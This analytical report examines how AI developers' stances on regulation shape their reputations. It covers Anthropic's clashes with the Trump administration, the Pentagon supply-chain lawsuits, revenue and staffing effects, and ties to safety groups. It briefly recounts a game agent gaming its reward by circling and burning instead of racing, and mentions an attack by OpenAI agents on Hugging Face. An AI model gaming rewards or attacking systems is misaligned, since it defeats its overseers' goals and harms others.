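Researchers should ask participants beforehand about their political party and their trust in AI companies. Afterwards, they should ask whether participants support the bill, how strict they think it is and how dangerous they think AI is. Asking these questions separately would identify anyone who believes the company's warning but rejects its bill. A second version with a much weaker bill would show whether a company's endorsement makes people overestimate the strength of a weak bill or underestimate that of a strong one.

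The experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose that 75% support the bill without an endorsement and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 70%, using the usual 5% standard for statistical significance. Each group then needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.70 × 0.30) / 0.05² ≈ 1,250

people, or about 6,250 for all five groups. That is fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited for their three experiments. Finding out whether the effect differs between Democrats and Republicans by five points would take about four times as many. Researchers could also run a smaller version with legislators and their staff, as Malhotra, Monin and Tomz did with officials, since lawmakers are the people whom the companies most need to persuade.

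## Reputational effects on the companies and on independent safety advocates

A developer's public position on regulation may change how officials, customers and employees see the company. Some of that reputation also carries over to independent groups that share its concerns. Anthropic's case is the best documented because the Trump administration openly attacked the company, first over its warnings about AI and later over its limits on military use of Claude.

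### Clark, Sacks and Hoffman

On October 13, 2025, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), a speech he had given at a conference in Berkeley. He compared humanity to a child who is afraid of shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes, but people who look closely at AI, he said, find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

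Clark expected the technology to go further than almost anyone thought, and he was "deeply afraid". He recalled an AI agent that he and Amodei had written about at OpenAI in 2016. In a boat-racing game, the agent kept driving its boat in circles and setting it on fire because that earned more points than finishing the race. Clark thought modern language models had the same basic problem, and he could see them starting to help build their successors.

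His policy requests were modest. He told listeners to force companies to share economic data, monitor their products' effects on children and mental health, and publish what they knew about misaligned systems. But he also said that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things", which a suspicious reader could take as a plan to exploit such a crisis.

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Whether Sacks was right depends on who would profit from particular rules, which his post did not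 discuss.

The investor Reid Hoffman then called Anthropic "one of the good guys". He acknowledged that his firm, Greylock, had invested in the company. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Sacks called Hoffman "the leading funder of lawfare and dirty tricks against President Trump", and that Elon Musk endorsed Sacks's reply. Less than a year later, Musk wrote "Dario is right". Hoffman is a prominent donor to Democrats, so his support may have made Anthropic look more partisan to Republicans.

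Amodei answered on October 21 with *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He quoted Vice President JD Vance with approval and listed the company's work for the government, including offering Claude to federal agencies for $1. He wrote that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the clause in SB 53 that exempts smaller companies. That supports his claim that Anthropic wanted to protect start-ups, but it also confirms that the company helped shape the bill. He also denied that Claude was politically biased, which 404 Media mocked in the headline *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*.

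There is no sign that the quarrel hurt Anthropic much at the time. Sacks denied targeting the company and pointed out that the White House had recently approved its Claude app for government use. Anthropic still took the damage seriously. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* (Jones, 2025) reports that Amodei met administration officials and senators of both parties in December to repair relations.

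### The dispute with the Department of Defense

Relations became much worse in early 2026, when the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". The department had awarded Anthropic a two-year, $200 million agreement in July 2025. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, saying that AI was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. The department answered that a private company could not set policy for the US government.

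When negotiations failed in late February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the company was a supply chain risk, a label that allows the government to exclude a supplier on security grounds, and told military contractors to stop doing business with it. A few days earlier, he had proposed using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide its technology, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*.

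Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9 because Hegseth had used two different laws (Erkul Dayanc, 2026, *US judge rules Trump administration's blacklisting of Anthropic illegal*). The courts reached opposite results.

| | San Francisco district court, August 27 | Washington appeals court, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | For Anthropic | For the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| Government's motive | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Rejected the claim of retaliation |
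| Security concern | No evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its models | "Ample support" for the Pentagon's fears |
| Practical effect | Ended one designation and Trump's government-wide ban | Pentagon may remove Claude and keep it out of contractors' defence work |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was meant to support. In it, the government assumed that Anthropic could still access its models after handing them over, a claim it later abandoned. National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) lists three independent grounds for her ruling: retaliation for protected speech, the lack of notice and a hearing, and a designation that exceeded Hegseth's legal authority. Anthropic lost its argument about the separation of powers.

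The appeals court in Washington was considering a different law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse military tasks. The majority accepted that the company might have "noble intentions", but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

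On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The dispute was about the terms of a contract, not a bill, so it is only indirect evidence of what a company risks by asking for regulation. But Anthropic's policy statements became part of it. Foretek (2026) reported in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* that a think tank allied with Trump urged the court in November to reject the rehearing and cited Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of frontier AI. A developer that says its models could be catastrophic gives its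 opponents a reason to keep them out of military systems, whatever its intent.

### What the dispute cost in customers and revenue

Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business and damaged its reputation before its stock-market listing (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). No outsider has measured that loss. Anthropic has good reason to estimate high because it is suing over the harm, and it can only guess what customers would otherwise have bought.

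Spread evenly over two years, the $200 million military contract comes to $50 million every six months, or about 0.3% of the $16.3 billion that Anthropic earned in the first half of 2026. If Anthropic lost billions, nearly all of the loss must have come from contractors and ordinary businesses that avoided Claude because of the ban.

Anthropic's total revenue kept growing. In October 2025 Amodei put it at an annual rate of $7 billion. In the third quarter of 2026 it was $16.8 billion, more than in the whole first half of the year and nearly ten times the October 2025 rate. Mowshowitz noticed that growth had slowed in that quarter, though he expected it to pick up again. These figures rule out a collapse in demand, but not a loss of billions. The ban could have cost Anthropic $2 billion in revenue in the first half without anyone being able to tell from its accounts.

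Consumers reacted quickly in Anthropic's favour. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Trump's ban. The next day, February 28, US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% from the day before, and downloads of Claude rose 51%, according to estimates by the analytics firm Sensor Tower. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. Altman later admitted that OpenAI's deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

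This is the clearest measured effect of either company's conduct on its users, but it covers a single day. A person who deletes an app may install it again a week later, and free users bring in little money. Anthropic had also advertised Claude during the Super Bowl three weeks earlier, although that cannot explain why so many people removed ChatGPT on one Saturday. These people were reacting to military use of AI, so the figures don't show whether consumers reward a company for supporting SB 53.

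The government's behaviour was contradictory. In June it restricted exports of Anthropic's most advanced models, then lifted the restrictions a few weeks later. It also discussed sensitive uses of Mythos with Anthropic while telling the court that it could not trust the company. Lin cited these discussions as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*. The discussions also suggest that a very capable model can protect a company from some of the consequences of a bad reputation.

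### Staff and investors

AI researchers are scarce, and many of them care about how their employer behaves. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on controlling very capable AI, resigned, saying that safety had taken a back seat to products. He joined Anthropic the same month. A year later, the venture capital firm SignalFire estimated that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. It also found that Anthropic had kept 80% of its recent hires, compared with 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta.

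These figures fit Amodei's claim that responsible practices attract recruits. However, Anthropic was growing fast, with many open jobs and rapidly rising shares, which would have drawn people from larger competitors in any case. SignalFire counted moves between companies but did not ask why people moved. Leike, a senior researcher, gave his reasons publicly, but they can't be assumed to hold for hundreds of engineers.

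The Pentagon dispute offers better evidence about motives. Several hundred employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's two limits, although Anthropic competed with their employers. OpenAI won defence business that Anthropic had given up, but Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its robotics work, resigned in March 2026 over the company's agreement with the Pentagon.

Researchers have also left Anthropic, despite its reputation for caution. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team, left in February 2026 and published a letter about how hard he had found it to let values govern actions. Another researcher left in September with a warning about human extinction. A company that recruits people by promising to be careful will employ many who notice when it falls short and are willing to say so.

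Anthropic disclosed its political risk to investors before they bought shares. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, reports that the company's filing for its stock-market listing lists the Pentagon and Amodei's reputation as risks. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic also warned that it could suffer for failing to take a position. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News that the company was asking investors to fund more autonomous AI while admitting that the technology's capabilities might outpace safety.

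In June, SAN suggested that the military ban might repel some investors and attract others. Anthropic raised a record sum in November, and most of the investors were probably thinking about revenue. The sum doesn't show whether they would have paid more if the company had been on better terms with the government.

There is less evidence about Meta. It has opposed new rules for years, and no one can trace a measured loss of users or staff to that position. It kept fewer of its recent hires than its competitors did, but its researchers had other reasons to leave, including repeated reorganisations. Meta avoided additional promises by refusing to sign the European Union's Code of Practice, but the European Commission has said that companies outside the Code may face more requests for information.

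### How a company's reputation spreads

The same week as Sacks's post, another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, widened the accusation. According to Nolan, Krishnan complained that an "AI safety industrial complex" was using its influence in California to impose AI rules on the other states. Clark was speaking for a company with billions of dollars in revenue, but some of the groups Krishnan was attacking had only a few staff and sold nothing.

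Michael Barnett and Andrew King measured this kind of spillover between companies in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), a study of the American chemical industry. An accident at one company also reduced the share prices of others, because investors could not easily tell a careful company from a careless one. Lawmakers have a similar problem when an AI company and a non-profit both warn them about misaligned models and ask for safety frameworks. But credibility is much harder to measure than share prices, and nobody has done a comparable study of AI safety groups.

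Shared vocabulary adds to the confusion. Researchers and campaigners were writing about "alignment" and "existential risk" years before Anthropic was founded in 2021, but a listener who first heard these terms from Amodei, its chief executive, may assume that everyone else got them from him. A more recent example is "pacing", which employees of AI companies used in a July 2026 letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, two months before Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. An advocate who uses the phrase need not be quoting him. The dates do not show whether the letter influenced Amodei or whether both drew on the same conversations inside the companies.

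Even a mistaken suspicion can be expensive for an independent group. In the earlier example, a warning from a company that would profit from a rule raised a listener's belief in the danger from 0.30 to 0.33, and agreement from a disinterested expert then raised it to 0.66. Now suppose the listener thinks that the expert's group simply repeats the company with probability s. The listener would expect the group to agree with the company with probability

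0.8(1 − s) + s if the danger is serious, and 0.2(1 − s) + s if it is not

If s is 0.5, these probabilities are 0.9 and 0.6, and the group's agreement raises the listener's belief only to 0.42. The group has lost most of its ability to persuade, although its evidence hasn't changed. A critic can therefore weaken a group's influence by making lawmakers doubt its independence, without answering its arguments.

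### The ties on record

The critics cite financial and professional ties as well as a shared vocabulary. They argue that a small circle of people invests in Anthropic, funds safety research, staffs the evaluators and advises governments, so the apparent agreement among independent experts really comes from one group repeating the same opinion. Several of these ties are real, and some appear in the organisations' own records.

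| Tie | Record | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic gave Public First $40 million | Press accounts of the two donations | Anthropic supplied half of the group's money |
| Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz invested in Anthropic and fund AI safety work | Anthropic's 2021 funding announcement | Major donors to the field had a financial interest in the company |
| Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei | Open Philanthropy's page on a 2017 grant to OpenAI, which disclosed their engagement | A close family tie |
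| Paul Christiano founded the organisation that METR grew out of and was a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Anthropic's 2023 announcement of the trustees | An overlap that ended in 2024 |
| METR uses free model access and computing credits from developers | METR's statements about its funding | It depends on companies for access, but says they do not pay for its evaluations |
| Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to start CSET | Open Philanthropy's 2019 grant record | An indirect tie through a shared funder |

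Public First comes closest to being an extension of Anthropic, because it receives half of its money from the company and would find it hard to ignore the company's wishes. Its co-founder, Brad Carson, also leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, so critics can easily connect that group with Anthropic too. Still, the money evidently did not stop Bores and Wiener from criticising Anthropic's leaked bill.

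The connection through Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, is older and more complicated. Moskovitz's fortune pays for most of its grants, which have supported a large part of the field. Karnofsky left the organisation in 2024 and joined Anthropic in early 2025. CSET's *Decoding Intentions* judged Anthropic's restraint more credible than OpenAI's, and one of its authors, Helen Toner, had worked at Open Philanthropy. Readers are entitled to know this, but Open Philanthropy had also given OpenAI $30 million, and Toner sat on OpenAI's board, so her professional ties to OpenAI were closer than her ties to Anthropic.

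METR answers its critics with its funding policy and its published work. It investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, and its founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. The policy does not remove every conflict of interest, because METR cannot do its work without access to models, and a developer may be less willing to share its next model after a very hostile report. This is true of every developer, not just Anthropic.

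Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar helped lead the expert group whose 2025 report influenced SB 53, and Anthropic has since named him its first chief global affairs officer. The appointment looks bad because the report recommended the kind of transparency law that Anthropic wanted. But the group had other leaders, Newsom chose them, and a later job offer is no evidence that Cuéllar wrote the report to please a future employer. Lawmakers might still reasonably ask experts to wait before joining a company affected by their advice.

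Opponents have made similar accusations about companies other than Anthropic. In 2025, while Musk was suing OpenAI, the company subpoenaed Encode and several other non-profits that had criticised it, to find out whether its competitors were backing them. Nathan Calvin of Encode said a sheriff's deputy brought the subpoena to his home, and that OpenAI had demanded his private messages about SB 53. Encode denied that Musk funded it. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case, so questions about its funding were fair.

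The subpoenas are the best-documented harm to independent groups. Answering one takes time and legal work that a group with a few employees can hardly spare. There is no comparable evidence that a safety group has lost a vote or a meeting with a lawmaker because of its supposed links with Anthropic. Krishnan and Sacks may have persuaded some Republicans to ignore such groups, but those Republicans might have opposed new rules anyway.

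Money could create a stronger tie in future. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that he and his co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. At the offer price, that would be roughly $120 billion, far more than anyone has spent on AI safety. If even a small part went to advocates and evaluators, many of them would depend on donors whose fortunes came from Anthropic and whose remaining shares could lose value under a strict law. It is still unknown how the founders will divide the money and what conditions they will set.

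### Accepting the company's terms or breaking with it

A safety group that wants a strict law may also need a developer's support to get any law passed, and the developer can make its support depend on a weaker bill. If the group agrees, it gives up some of what it wanted and looks more like the developer's ally. If it refuses, opponents can say that even the most cautious developer thinks the group is unreasonable.

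Encode has done both. It co-sponsored SB 53, a weaker bill than SB 1047, and Anthropic endorsed the bill. Thirteen months later, Calvin publicly attacked Anthropic's draft federal bill. Anthropic promised changes within days, so the break seems to have been more useful than quiet acceptance. Calvin could be effective partly because people did not expect Encode to attack Anthropic, just as listeners in the persuasion experiments were more persuaded by speakers whose positions surprised them.

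It is harder to show that advocacy groups have kept quiet to stay on good terms with a company. Encode may have accepted the weaker SB 53 because Newsom had vetoed the stronger bill, not because Anthropic preferred it. Evidence of pressure from the company would be messages or testimony showing that a group gave up a demand in return for Anthropic's support. No such record has become public, so the idea that groups have held back for this reason remains a plausible conjecture.

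Other groups avoid the problem by rejecting the company's whole approach. Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which in October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Amodei regards even a pause as undesirable. The institute's July 2025 safety index gave Anthropic the highest grade of any company, but only a C+, and no company scored above a D on planning for existential risk. In September 2025 the activist Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office to demand that the company stop building more powerful AI.

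Groups like these have little reason to fear losing Anthropic's goodwill, but their independence leaves them with less access to unreleased models and to officials who prefer a proposal that at least one developer will accept. They also unintentionally help Anthropic, because its requests look moderate next to a demand for a ban.

Employees are in the most awkward position. Those who signed *Pacing the Frontier* took a public position on the speed of their own industry, while their salaries and often their savings depended on its growth. Their support is more credible than an outsider's because many of them could lose money if companies slowed down. But critics can also count each signatory as another voice for an employer that is asking for the same thing. This criticism became much easier to make about Anthropic's employees in September, when Amodei adopted pacing as company policy.

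The Pentagon dispute could discourage other developers from adopting limits. Seventeen former national security officials made this argument when they asked the appeals court to reconsider. They wrote that no company could keep a promise to develop its products safely if "any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation", as quoted in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Their prediction is reasonable, but they named no developer that had dropped a safeguard for this reason, and a company that did so would probably not announce it.
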